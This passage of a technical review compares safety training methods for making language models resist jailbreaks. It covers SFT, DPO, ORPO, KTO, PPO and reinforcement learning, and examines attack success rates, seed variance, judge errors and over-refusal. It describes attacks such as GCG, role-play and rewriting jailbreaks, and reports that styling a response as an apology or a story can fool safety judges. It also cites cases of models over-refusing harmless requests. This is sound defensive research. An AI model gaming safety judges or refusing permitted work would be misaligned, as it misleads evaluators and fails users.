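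Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when to refuse. After DPO, however, the models were close to the untrained model in over-refusal, in the quality of their Hausa and in helpfulness on harmless requests, so DPO may have undone much of what SFT taught instead of refining it. Comparing the models' replies to the same prompts would help to tell these explanations apart. Many of the 7,000 uncorrected pairs contained two safe responses, which may be why adding them helped SFT and did almost nothing for DPO.

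### ORPO and SFT on three models

The largest reported advantage for preference training is in Nguyen, Dras and Naseem's *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026). They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B with SFT, SFT on responses that include reasoning about safety, and ORPO.

ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss, needs no frozen copy of the starting model, unlike DPO. In its standard form, that term compares odds instead of the log probabilities that Vennemeyer and colleagues used:

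$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right),\qquad \text{odds}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the model's length-adjusted probability for a response, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preference term. The SFT term keeps raising the probability of the preferred response even after the model has learned to rank the pair correctly. ORPO should therefore continue to make an unlikely refusal more likely at the point where DPO tends to stop doing so.

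The team tested the models on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and 420 prompts built from harmful requests in StrongREJECT. The 420 prompts included plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak. They measured over-refusal on 250 XSTest prompts that look alarming but are harmless.

| Test and model | Base model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak ASR, Llama | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
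| WildJailbreak ASR, Gemma | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| WildJailbreak ASR, Qwen | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |
| StrongREJECT ASR, Llama | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| StrongREJECT ASR, Gemma | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| StrongREJECT ASR, Qwen | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Over-refusal, Llama | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Over-refusal, Gemma | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
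| Over-refusal, Qwen | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Models trained with ORPO had a lower attack success rate than those trained with SFT in all six comparisons, with a gap of 40.8 points for Gemma on WildJailbreak. For every model, the ORPO version also refused fewer harmless prompts than the SFT version, so its robustness didn't come simply from refusing more of everything.

The training data in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison is only partly matched across the methods, though they describe it as fixed. SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 safety prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions with answers labelled safe or unsafe. ORPO needs a rejected response for every prompt, so the team matched the 4,000 safety prompts against the original BeaverTails data and obtained a training set of 11,179 examples. It is unclear from their description what share of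 that set is safety data.

Safety examples probably made up a larger share of ORPO's data than of SFT's, though the exact share is uncertain. They made up 20% of the SFT data. Their share of the ORPO data was 36% if it included only 4,000 safety examples, and 100% if the whole set came from BeaverTails, as the description suggests. In that case, over three passes through the data, the ORPO model would have had about 33,500 exposures to safety examples, compared with 12,000 for the SFT model, and would have trained on no ordinary instructions. ORPO would also have had fewer updates, about 260 compared with about 470 for SFT.

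The models' general ability scores hint that ORPO did miss out on ordinary data. On 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, Llama scored 35.5% after SFT and 28.5% after ORPO, while random guessing would give 25%. Gemma also scored lower after ORPO. These gaps are uncertain with so few questions, but a model that answers ordinary questions badly may also be worse at answering harmful ones.

The safe replies may also have differed, because SFT used another team's version of the data, while ORPO's pairs came from the original BeaverTails. Changing the replies can have a large effect. For example, the reasoning version of SFT used the same loss and prompts as plain SFT but added reasoning written by GPT-4o. This lowered Llama's ASR on StrongREJECT by 27.6 points, most of the 33.1-point gap between plain SFT and ORPO. It made little difference to Llama or Qwen on WildJailbreak, so the reasoning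 text can't explain ORPO's lead there.

The team's study of the models' internals also fails to isolate the effect of the training objective. They measured each model's refusal direction, the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO were more alike than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. Adding reasoning to the replies therefore changed this measure more than switching to ORPO did, even though ORPO came with different data. Similarly, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-Tuning?* by Samyak Jain and others, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, traced the failures of SFT, DPO and unlearning to the small changes that all three make to the weights of certain layers.

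Training the SFT model on ORPO's 11,179 prompts and preferred responses would remove most of these doubts. Without that comparison, the results are good evidence that this ORPO recipe beats this SFT recipe, but they only weakly indicate how much of the gap comes from the training objective.

### Four preference methods on the same pairs

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, found large differences between four preference-training methods. They took a LLaMA 7B model that had already gone through SFT on ordinary instructions and continued its training with PPO, DPO, ORPO or Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses labelled good or bad instead of pairs.

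The team used the same training data for all four methods, about half from PKU-SafeRLHF and the rest ordinary preference data. From PKU-SafeRLHF, they kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to harmful requests from three sources. The team used none of these requests in training, but the PKU-SafeRLHF ones resemble the training data most closely.

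| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only, no safety data | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| SFT only, best of 16 replies | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

The model in the first row never saw the safety data, so that row is not a fair test of SFT. This is the same problem as with checkpoints A and B. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge it in their limitations and explain that they aimed to measure what adding safety preferences does to an existing SFT model. An SFT model trained on the preferred responses in the same mixture would have completed the comparison.

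The comparison among the four methods is much better matched because all four began with the same weights and data, so any gap between them must come from the methods or the settings the team chose for them. On requests like those in training, they were within 6 points of one another, but on DataAdvisor they were almost 50 points apart. Testing only on familiar requests would have missed most of that difference.

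Those settings did differ, with ORPO's learning rate eight times that of DPO and KTO, and PPO's ten times. The ranking also changed on a second model, Qwen2, which the team trained with three of the methods. The KTO version gave harmful answers to 15.8% of DataAdvisor requests, compared with 42.1% for DPO and 59.8% for ORPO, whereas on LLaMA, DPO had done far better than KTO. Because the team used one set of training settings per method and two models, the results don't support a general ranking of DPO and KTO.

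ORPO came last of these methods on both models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that its imitation term is the cause, because SFT tends to generalise less well to unfamiliar requests. But the same term should also help by keeping refusals likely, so the theory could have explained either result. ORPO's last place doesn't contradict its lead over SFT in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, since a method can be better than SFT and still worse than DPO. Given this result, though, it is unwise to treat ORPO as representative of preference training in general.

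For the second row of the table, the team had the original SFT model write 16 replies to each request and used PPO's reward model to pick the best. Although the reward model had been trained on the safety data, this selection barely reduced harmful answers, probably because many sets of 16 contained no safe reply. PPO used the same reward model to change the weights, and cut the rate of harmful answers on DataAdvisor from 91.4% to 0.4%. The SFT model already answered most requests like those in PKU-SafeRLHF safely, so PPO had plenty of safe replies to reward during training, and the resulting caution carried over to requests that the SFT model had almost always answered.

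These were harmful requests without added jailbreaks. The over-refusal test was also easy, because it used ordinary harmless instructions. With nearly every method, the model refused fewer than 3% of them.

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) used jailbreaks to compare DPO with three kinds of steering. Steering alters a model's internal activity as it writes, without changing its weights. Every method used the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF on each of three instruction-tuned models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The table gives averages over the three models.

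| Method | ASR, role-play jailbreak | ASR, instructions against refusing | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 28.8% | 20.5% |
| DPO | 2.7% | 1.7% | 27.7% |
| Steering by average difference | 40.7% | 29.1% | 21.7% |
| Steering by a trained classifier | 40.9% | 28.9% | 20.3% |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8% | 19.8% | 28.1% |

DPO reduced the success of both jailbreaks to under 3% but increased over-refusal by about 7 points. Simple steering used the same examples and had almost no effect, so sharing safety data is not enough to make two methods equal. The study did not include an SFT model, so it does not show whether SFT on the 5,406 safe responses would have worked as well as DPO.

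The team also varied the data for DPO on the smallest model. Pairs with one safe and one unsafe response gave better results than the unfiltered dataset, in which many pairs lack this contrast. This agrees with the difference between SI and HH-RLHF, and here only the pairs changed.

The DPO models lost much of this protection when Guan and colleagues fine-tuned them on 20,000 ordinary instructions. The role-play jailbreak's success rate rose from 2.7% to 43.6%. It also rose for the models without DPO, from 41.1% to 73.5%, so DPO still gave some benefit. A comparison of SFT and DPO could come out differently if the models were tested after more ordinary training.

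### Reinforcement learning and stronger SFT baselines

Kim and colleagues continued training one checkpoint with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning performed best, but the SFT data were unfiltered answers from DeepSeek-R1. The team tried two other versions of SFT to see whether better data or more training would close the gap.

For one version, they sampled 16 answers to each prompt and kept the eight that scored highest under the reward used in reinforcement learning. The SFT data therefore contained much of the same information about which answers were good as reinforcement learning used. For the other, they reused the harmful prompts from the initial round of SFT and trained for twice as many passes. Neither version resisted attacks nearly as well as reinforcement learning. This makes poor answers a less likely reason for SFT's weakness, although the selected answers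 still weren't the model's own.

Other details suggest that SFT and DPO were still at a disadvantage. SFT and DPO models barely became safer when the team increased the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% of the 2,000 prompts. In most other experiments, adding safety data to SFT had a large effect, so something may have stopped these models from learning properly, possibly the learning rate. It was $3\times10^{-4}$ for both methods, 300 times the rate that Shi and colleagues and Janiak and colleagues used for DPO on larger models. Kim and colleagues report that SFT's results depended more on the learning rate than on the choice of answers or the amount of training.

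The shared starting checkpoint also favoured reinforcement learning. The team found that a heavier first round of SFT left the model with too little variety for reinforcement learning to explore, so they chose a lighter round, which improved reinforcement learning's final results. A shared checkpoint removes one source of confounding, but it isn't neutral if researchers choose it to suit one method.

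DPO's training data also differed from the other methods' data. The team ranked eight responses to each prompt, formed four pairs, and used a variant of DPO that adds an SFT loss on the preferred response. In principle, the added loss corrects DPO's failure to account for whether the refusal is likely, but DPO still lagged behind. Because the learning rate was high, this result is weak evidence against the idea.

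The size of the gap depended on the type of attack. The table compares models for which half of the training prompts were harmful. It covers only responses in which the model finished reasoning and went on to answer.

| Attack | ASR after SFT | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 17.3% | 7.2% |
| Another model rewriting the request | 27.0% | 5.6% |

Reinforcement learning was ahead by about 10 points under GCG and 21 under the rewriting attack. The team also trained a model by reinforcement learning without reasoning. SFT with reasoning was safer than this model under GCG but less safe under the rewriting attack. A study that used only GCG could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from one that used only the rewriting attack about whether reasoning or reinforcement learning matters more.

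In early reinforcement learning runs with only harmful prompts, the model learned to refuse almost anything, including a question about how to shoot a goal in football. Adding harmless prompts, with a separate reward for helpful answers, prevented this. The apparent effect of reinforcement learning on safety and over-refusal therefore depends on the other prompts in the mixture, even if the harmful prompts stay the same.

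### The comparisons side by side

None of the comparisons between SFT and DPO or ORPO trained the SFT model on the rejected responses as examples to avoid, so any lead for DPO or ORPO may not be due to its loss function. The table lists what each experiment matched and which method did better.

| Study | Methods | What matched | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan and colleagues | SFT, DPO | starting model, prompts, preferred refusals | only DPO used rejected responses | DPO more robust on two Gemma models; level on Gemini |
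| Meade and colleagues, control | SFT, DPO | base model, dataset | only DPO used rejected responses | no difference under GCG |
| Shi and colleagues | SFT, SFT then DPO | starting model, dataset | DPO model had extra training and rejected responses | DPO added 17.1 points of safe replies on SI and 0.9 on HH-RLHF |
| Lemofouet and colleagues | SFT, SFT then DPO | starting model, prompts | DPO model had extra training and rejected responses | no measurable safety difference; less over-refusal and worse Hausa after DPO |
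| Nguyen and colleagues | SFT, ORPO | base model, learning rate, passes over the data | number and mix of examples, possibly the safe replies | ORPO more robust on all three models |
| Kim and colleagues | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | starting checkpoint, prompts, approximate computation | responses, learning rate | reinforcement learning best |
| Janiak and colleagues | PPO, DPO, KTO, ORPO | starting checkpoint, preference data | training settings; the SFT baseline had no safety data | PPO and DPO safest on LLaMA, KTO on Qwen2 |
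| Guan and colleagues | DPO, steering | starting models, safety pairs | only DPO changed the weights; no SFT model | DPO most robust |

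## Measuring robustness: seeds, attacks, judges and over-refusal

Matching the data removes one explanation for a robustness gap between two checkpoints, but chance and measurement can still create or hide one. A team usually trains each checkpoint once, picks a few attacks and uses another language model to score the responses. Each of these choices can change an attack success rate by several percentage points, and some by 20 or more.

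### Two runs of the same recipe

A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. In pretraining it usually sets the initial weights and the order of the text, and in later stages only the order of the examples. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different models.

Chang and colleagues measured how much this matters for jailbreaks. They took one-billion-parameter base models from 25 pretraining recipes, each with a different mix of text, and used three pretraining seeds per recipe. They put each of the 75 base models through the same SFT and DPO twice, with a different post-training seed each time, and compared the non-refusal rates of the resulting 150 models on the same jailbroken requests.

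A researcher who compared one model from each of two recipes would have ranked the recipes in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, taking the averages of all six models per recipe as the correct order. A single model's rate estimated its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 points, nearly as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation among the recipe averages. Using three base models per recipe reduced the standard error to 1.99 points (3.44/√3).

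Comparing SFT and DPO from one shared checkpoint avoids part of this problem, because both models inherit the same pretraining run. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in non-refusal rates to the recipe, 32% to the base model within a recipe and 19% to the post-training seed. With the 3.44-point error, these shares imply a standard deviation of about 2.1 points between post-training seeds. If each method is run once from the shared checkpoint, the difference between the two models would have a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap of less than about 6 points could be chance.

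That threshold is rough because it assumes that both methods vary equally with the seed, but a direct test gave similar numbers. When the team fixed the SFT model and changed only the order of the DPO examples, refusal rates varied by 2.8 to 7.6 points across three runs, depending on the test set. By this standard, ORPO's 40.8-point lead over SFT on Gemma is much too large for the seed to explain.

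Seeds also affect which attack looks strongest. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 jailbreak templates by how well they worked on each model. The same template ranked first on both models in 67% of pairs that differed in post-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs that differed in pretraining seed. Even when one template led another by 10 to 20 points, a new pretraining run reversed the order a quarter of the time. A team that picks the strongest attack on its own base model may therefore report a gap that another team, with a different base model, can't reproduce.

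Other teams need the checkpoint itself, not just the seed, to replicate a result. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, and small variations in GPU calculations made the runs diverge. After post-training, the three versions' patterns of failure correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for models with different pretraining seeds and 0.985 for models built on the same saved base model.

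All these models had one billion parameters or fewer, and all went through the same kind of SFT and DPO. Seeds may have a smaller or larger effect in bigger models. Testing this requires several complete pretraining runs of the same recipe, which few teams can afford.

### Success rates with and without the attack

The HarmBench results for OpenChat and Starling showed that a rise in ASR can mislead if it is reported without the rate for plain requests. This table, which uses invented figures, also includes the share of refusals that the jailbreak overturns.

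| Measure | Checkpoint C | Checkpoint D |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on plain requests | 40% | 5% |
| ASR with the jailbreak | 60% | 30% |
| Rise | 20 points | 25 points |
| Share of refusals overturned | 33% | 26% |

C looks more robust by the rise in ASR, the measure that Meade and colleagues used, and D looks more robust by the final rate. The last row divides the rise by the share of requests that the model refused in plain form:

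$$\text{overturned} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

Here $p_0$ is the ASR on plain requests and $p_1$ the ASR with the jailbreak. The formula assumes that the jailbreak never turns a harmful answer into a refusal or an incoherent reply. Some jailbreaks do, so it is better to count request by request. Someone deploying a model cares most about $p_1$. A researcher asking whether trained refusals hold up under a jailbreak also needs $p_0$, because a method that only teaches a model to refuse plain requests can lower both rates.

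Plain requests should get as many attempts as jailbroken ones, because otherwise harmful answers that repetition alone would have produced are attributed to the jailbreak. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, treated plain requests as an attack and sampled them repeatedly.

The number of attempts can change which checkpoint looks more robust. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the success rate of a single attempt from the rate when an attacker makes many attempts and keeps the best. Suppose one model always answers the same 10% of harmful requests and never answers the rest, while another answers every harmful request 10% of the time. Both have an ASR of 10% on one attempt. After 20 attempts, the first is still at 10% and the second has reached 88%. A training method that makes a model's responses less varied may therefore make it look more robust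 under repeated attempts, even if it doesn't lower the success rate of a single attempt.

### Fixed prompts and optimised attacks

A fixed set of jailbreaks gives every checkpoint the same test and takes little compute to repeat, but it measures resistance to prompts that people or programs wrote for other models. An optimised attack adapts its wording to each model, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

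The two kinds of test can disagree, as they did for the two versions of consistency training that Han and colleagues compared. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried 13 attacks on ten models in *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments. An attack that mutates known jailbreak templates succeeded 23% of the time against Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 85% against Mistral-7B-Instruct. An adaptive search that adjusts its wording to the target succeeded 97% and 91% of the time, respectively. Llama would therefore look far more robust if only the template attack were used, but the adaptive search alone would show almost no difference because both success rates were close to the maximum.

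Xu and colleagues also built prompts on one set of models and reused them on another. The average success rate on the new models ranged from about 4% to 43%, depending on the attack. For three attacks, the prompts worked better on average on the new models than on the original ones, which Xu and colleagues attribute to weaker safety training in the new models. Transferred prompts that succeed are good evidence of a weakness, but their failure is weak evidence of robustness because they may suit other models better.

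Comparisons using optimised attacks are fair only if each checkpoint faces the same attack effort. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attacks in the survey used from about 900 to about 444,000 tokens per harmful goal. If a team searches for 1,000 steps against an SFT model and 100 against a DPO model, the DPO model will look more robust regardless of the effect of its training.

Attack effort is often unequal in less obvious ways. A time limit allows fewer attack steps against a model that writes long answers, such as one trained to reason before replying. A team may also tune an attack on the checkpoint it had first, then use the same settings on the other, where they work less well. Counting steps, queries and restarts removes some of this unfairness, and plotting attack success against effort removes more because it shows whether one checkpoint resists the attack or only takes longer to break.

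The attacks are random too. Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts for each of 12 harmful questions, using an attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites a request sent to another. For nine of the questions, some prompts worked and others failed. Running such an attack only once per request can therefore make two equally robust checkpoints appear to differ, especially on a small test set.

### Judges and response style

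A judge's errors can be as large as any effect of training. Chang and colleagues used WildGuard, a moderation classifier, to judge responses to jailbroken requests, and measured an average non-refusal rate of 0.528 across models. Two authors then labelled 400 responses by hand, without seeing WildGuard's labels. Correcting for the errors they found lowered the average to 0.278 (95% interval 0.230 to 0.324). WildGuard had flagged nearly every response that they counted as compliance, but about half of the responses it flagged were refusals or incoherent text.

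An earlier audit by the same team found that the judge was about 84% accurate on the two sets of jailbroken requests and between 91% and 94% accurate on the five other sets. A judge validated on ordinary responses may do noticeably worse on responses to jailbreaks.

A judge that has the same error rates on every checkpoint mostly shrinks the gaps between them. Let $s$ be the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and $a$ the share of other responses that it wrongly flags. When $s$ and $a$ are the same for both checkpoints, the reported gap in ASR is the true gap multiplied by $s-a$. Chang and colleagues' hand labels imply that $s$ is about 0.98 and $a$ about 0.37, so a true gap of 10 points would be reported as about 6 points.

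The more serious problem arises when $a$ differs between checkpoints, which training methods can easily cause by changing how a model refuses. SFT copies the style of the refusals in its demonstrations, which may be a short stock apology. Preference training favours the style that won the comparisons, which may be a longer reply that discusses the subject and redirects the user. Suppose an SFT checkpoint and a preference-trained checkpoint both truly comply with 20% of jailbroken requests, and the judge catches 95% of those responses. If the judge also wrongly flags 2% of the short apologies and 15% of the longer replies, it reports an ASR of 21% for the SFT checkpoint and 31% for the preference-trained one.

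Several teams have shown that judges respond to style. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested apologies because models often apologise when they refuse. Schwinn and colleagues report that, in those tests, adding an apology to the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite responses in other styles while keeping their meaning. Rewriting them as stories raised the share of harmful responses that the HarmBench judge missed by 24 percentage points, and the share that WildGuard missed by 12. Llama Guard changed less and in the other direction, with the share of safe responses it wrongly flagged rising by 6 points.

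*Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that adding even one decorative sentence to a response changed between 8% and 20% of some judges' verdicts. It recommends restyling the responses, rescoring them and publishing the share of changed verdicts alongside the main result. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the responses fixed and varied the wording of the judge's instructions. The measured harm rate moved by up to 39.6 points for copyright requests and not at all for harassment. Results from two papers that use the same judge model but different instructions may therefore not be comparable.

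Schwinn and colleagues provide direct evidence that a judge's accuracy depends on the model it is judging. They collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four models under five kinds of attack, and tested four judges on a subset that was half harmful and half harmless. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. They conclude that judges do little better than chance in adversarial tests.

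That conclusion is too broad for the data. People labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample consists mostly of difficult cases and leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. But a flagged response counts as a successful attack, and people rated 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmless.

Repeated attempts make a judge's false alarms much more damaging. If the judge wrongly flags a share $a$ of harmless responses and an attacker tries $k$ times, the chance of at least one false alarm on a request that the model never answers is $1-(1-a)^k$. With a 1% error rate and 100 attempts, that chance is 63%. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack that makes many random variations of a request had the highest success rate before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. False alarms would inflate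 the measured success rate most for a checkpoint with wordy refusals, because longer refusals give the judge more chances to make a mistake.

Adding more judges helps only partly. Chang and colleagues found that when WildGuard and a second classifier agreed, their shared label was correct more than 90% of the time, but Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges were almost unanimous but wrong. The most reliable check is to have people label a sample of responses from each checkpoint without knowing which checkpoint produced them. The sample has to be fairly large. With about 16 labelled responses per pretraining recipe, Chang and colleagues got estimates of the judge's precision ranging from 1% to 89%, a spread that chance alone could explain. Even with 100 flagged responses per checkpoint, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 10 percentage points.

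Human labels need clear rules too. The two annotators in that audit disagreed 28 times about whether a response was a refusal or harmless compliance, and in 27 of those cases the same annotator chose refusal.

### Test prompts in the training data

Safety datasets and jailbreak benchmarks often draw on the same public collections, so a model may be tested on prompts it was trained on. Chang and colleagues checked their test prompts for long runs of words shared with the training data, and removed 240 of about 6,500. Nearly all of the 240 came from HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks, where they removed 18 of the 114 templates entirely.

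Xu and colleagues tested how much such exposure matters. They fine-tuned two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, directly on HarmBench and attacked them again with the same 13 methods. Average ASR fell by 27.9 percentage points on HarmBench and by 26.1 points on a new set of harmful requests chosen to overlap with HarmBench as little as possible.

Taken at face value, these results mean that the models learned mostly general caution and memorised little. Training on a benchmark's prompts then works like any other safety training, so if checkpoint B has seen HarmBench and checkpoint A hasn't, B will probably do better on new prompts too. A team that tests only on new prompts could still credit the difference to B's training method. Testing on new prompts helps check for memorisation, but removing the confounding requires training both checkpoints on matched safety data.

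However, the two drops may not be nearly equal. In the published results, all 13 figures for the fine-tuned Qwen model on the new requests are identical to those for the fine-tuned Mistral model on HarmBench, so one column was probably copied over the other by mistake. If the Qwen column is wrong, only Mistral's results can be used to compare the drops. Mistral's ASR fell by about 35 points on HarmBench and 18 on the new requests, so about half of the gain would be specific to HarmBench. If the Mistral column is wrong, Qwen's ASR fell by more on the new requests than on HarmBench.

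Xu and colleagues also argue that exposure can't explain the robustness of newer models, because older models still had an average ASR of 32.1% on HarmBench after fine-tuning, compared with 19.8% for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But these were two of the most robust newer models in the survey. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, also released after HarmBench, had average rates of about 62%.

Overlap between training and test prompts can distort a comparison even when both arms have the same training data. One method may make the model memorise prompts more thoroughly, for example by making more passes over them, and would then gain more from the overlap. Removing exact and near matches reduces this risk, but a model still has an advantage when its training and test prompts come from the same source. That advantage was large when Chang and colleagues swapped the safety data.

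### Models that refuse more of everything

A checkpoint can lower its ASR without getting any better at recognising harm. Checkpoint A from the invented example had an ASR of 60%. Suppose its developer adds a filter that tosses a coin for every prompt and refuses on heads. The ASR falls to 30%, close to checkpoint B's 25%. If A used to refuse 4% of harmless requests, it now refuses 52%. In general, when a filter refuses a random share $q$ of prompts, the two rates become

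$$\text{ASR}' = (1-q)\,\text{ASR}, \qquad R' = R + q\,(1-R)$$

where $R$ is the refusal rate on harmless requests. A study that reported only the ASR would call the coin a strong defence. Xu and colleagues mention the extreme version, a defence that always returns safe-looking but useless text and still counts as robust.

Real training produces milder versions of the same thing, sometimes by chance. When Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the DPO examples, the run that refused the most of HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks also refused the most harmless requests from OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts that look harmful.

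| DPO run | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.6% | 37.3% | 18.3 points |
| Second | 49.9% | 29.7% | 20.2 points |
| Third | 50.9% | 30.9% | 20.0 points |

The first run looks about 5 points more robust than the others. But its refusal rate on harmless requests was also 6 to 8 points higher, so it was probably more inclined to refuse in general and no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If the first run had used DPO and the second some other method, a team without the OR-Bench results could have reported a modest benefit from DPO.

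A lower ASR is more convincing when over-refusal stays level or also falls, as it did when Nguyen and colleagues compared ORPO with SFT. Ordinary questions about cooking or Python won't reveal over-refusal, because almost any model will answer them, even one that has learned to refuse every role-play. The test should therefore include harmless requests that contain alarming words and others written in the style of the jailbreaks used in the attack.

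## A worked design and how to report it

Suppose a team wants to know whether DPO or RLHF makes a model harder to jailbreak than further SFT, and whether the answer depends on how much safety data the model gets. The team needs to train separate copies of one checkpoint with each method at several proportions of safety data, including zero. Kim and colleagues came closest to this design, comparing SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning at five proportions of harmful prompts. But their lowest proportion was 10%, and they had already trained the shared starting checkpoint on about 3,600 responses to harmful prompts. Their results therefore can't show how the methods compare when safety data are scarce or absent.

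### Twelve cells from one checkpoint

Three methods and four safety shares make twelve cells. Each cell uses 20,000 prompts.

| Safety share | Harmful requests | Harmless look-alikes | Ordinary prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% | 200 | 1,000 | 18,800 | 20,000 |
| 3% | 600 | 1,000 | 18,400 | 20,000 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |

To raise the share of harmful requests, the team replaces ordinary examples with harmful ones, so the total number of examples stays the same. The 3% mixture should include the 200 harmful requests from the 1% mixture, and the 10% mixture should include all 600 from the 3% mixture. The proportion of plain to disguised requests should be the same at every level.

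These levels cover the range in which Bianchi and colleagues saw SFT models go from answering most harmful requests to refusing too many harmless ones. The look-alikes, which resemble harmful requests but come with helpful answers, should limit over-refusal. Their number stays fixed so that it can't cause differences in over-refusal between levels. They also teach the model something about the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, so the 0% level, which has no harmful requests, is not quite free of safety data.

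The base model should come from a project that publishes its data at every stage, such as OLMo. The team trains the shared SFT checkpoint itself, on an instruction mixture without the labelled safety sets, because 200 extra requests may have no visible effect on a model already trained on 100,000. This checkpoint will probably still refuse some requests, because the general chat data contains refusals, so the team should test it before continuing. Chang and colleagues required in advance that every model's average non-refusal rate on jailbroken requests lie between 10% and 90%. A similar rule makes sense here, since no method can improve much on a checkpoint that already refuses nearly everything.

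### Preparing the data once

The team gathers all the prompts in one pool and removes any that overlap with the tests before dividing the pool among the cells, because filtering each cell separately could leave the cells with different numbers of rows. If the team wants to compare its models with an existing model that was trained on a test set, it can retrain that model without the test prompts, as Kim and colleagues did for two defended models whose training data had included XSTest.

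The ordinary rows also need to be searched for safety prompts. Chang and colleagues used a public mix of 378,301 preference pairs in which no source carried a safety label, and found that 14,534 pairs reused a safety prompt from the SFT data word for word. A random 20,000 pairs from that mix would contain about 770 of them. Some of those prompts are harmless, but a team that drew its ordinary rows from this mix could have more safety prompts in its 0% cells than the 600 it deliberately adds to its 3% cells.

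Next, the team produces one preferred and one rejected response for each prompt and uses the same pairs in every cell. For harmful requests, the preferred response refuses and the rejected one complies. *QA-LIGN* (2025) got pairs with a clear contrast by taking the preferred response from a safety-tuned Llama model and the rejected one from an uncensored variant of the same model.

SFT trains on the preferred responses and DPO on the pairs. For RLHF, the team trains a reward model on the same pairs, then uses the same prompts for reinforcement learning. Each safety share needs its own reward model, because one trained on the 10% pairs would bring safety data into the 0% cell. Kim and colleagues used an outside moderation tool to score answers to harmful prompts. Using one here would also give the RLHF model information about harm that the SFT and DPO models never received.

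The same number of safety rows can carry different weight in SFT and DPO. Lambert and colleagues sum the SFT loss over tokens, which weights every token equally, whereas averaging within each example weights every example equally. Suppose refusals are 50 tokens long and ordinary answers 400. With the summed loss, responses to the 2,000 harmful requests in the 10% mixture supply only about 1.4% of the tokens that SFT learns from, but those requests make up 10% of the DPO pairs. Longer refusals that explain the problem and offer a safe alternative would narrow this gap. Either way, the team should report the safety share in tokens as well as rows.

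### Tuning, training and testing

Each method gets the same number of trial runs, say nine, at the 3% share and with validation prompts that don't appear in the final tests. The team decides beforehand how to pick the settings, for instance by taking the lowest ASR among those that keep over-refusal under 10%, and then uses them at all four shares. Checking whether a baseline stopped training too early also helps. *QA-LIGN* trained one DPO baseline for as many steps as its own method and another for eight times as many. It also warns that a smaller batch size may make a DPO model safer but much less helpful on harmless prompts, so choosing settings by ASR alone could produce a poor model.

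Good training curves don't show that a method has changed the model's behaviour. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a small study of a Brazilian-Portuguese model, the model trained with DPO learned to rank nearly all of its training pairs correctly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The team therefore has to look at generated answers from every cell before interpreting a null result.

With three seeds per cell, the design takes 36 runs, and the team should report all of them. Lambert and colleagues trained several SFT seeds for Tülu 3 and kept the best; the three 70B runs had average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. Keeping the best seed is sensible for a product, but in a comparison it would favour whichever method varies most from seed to seed.

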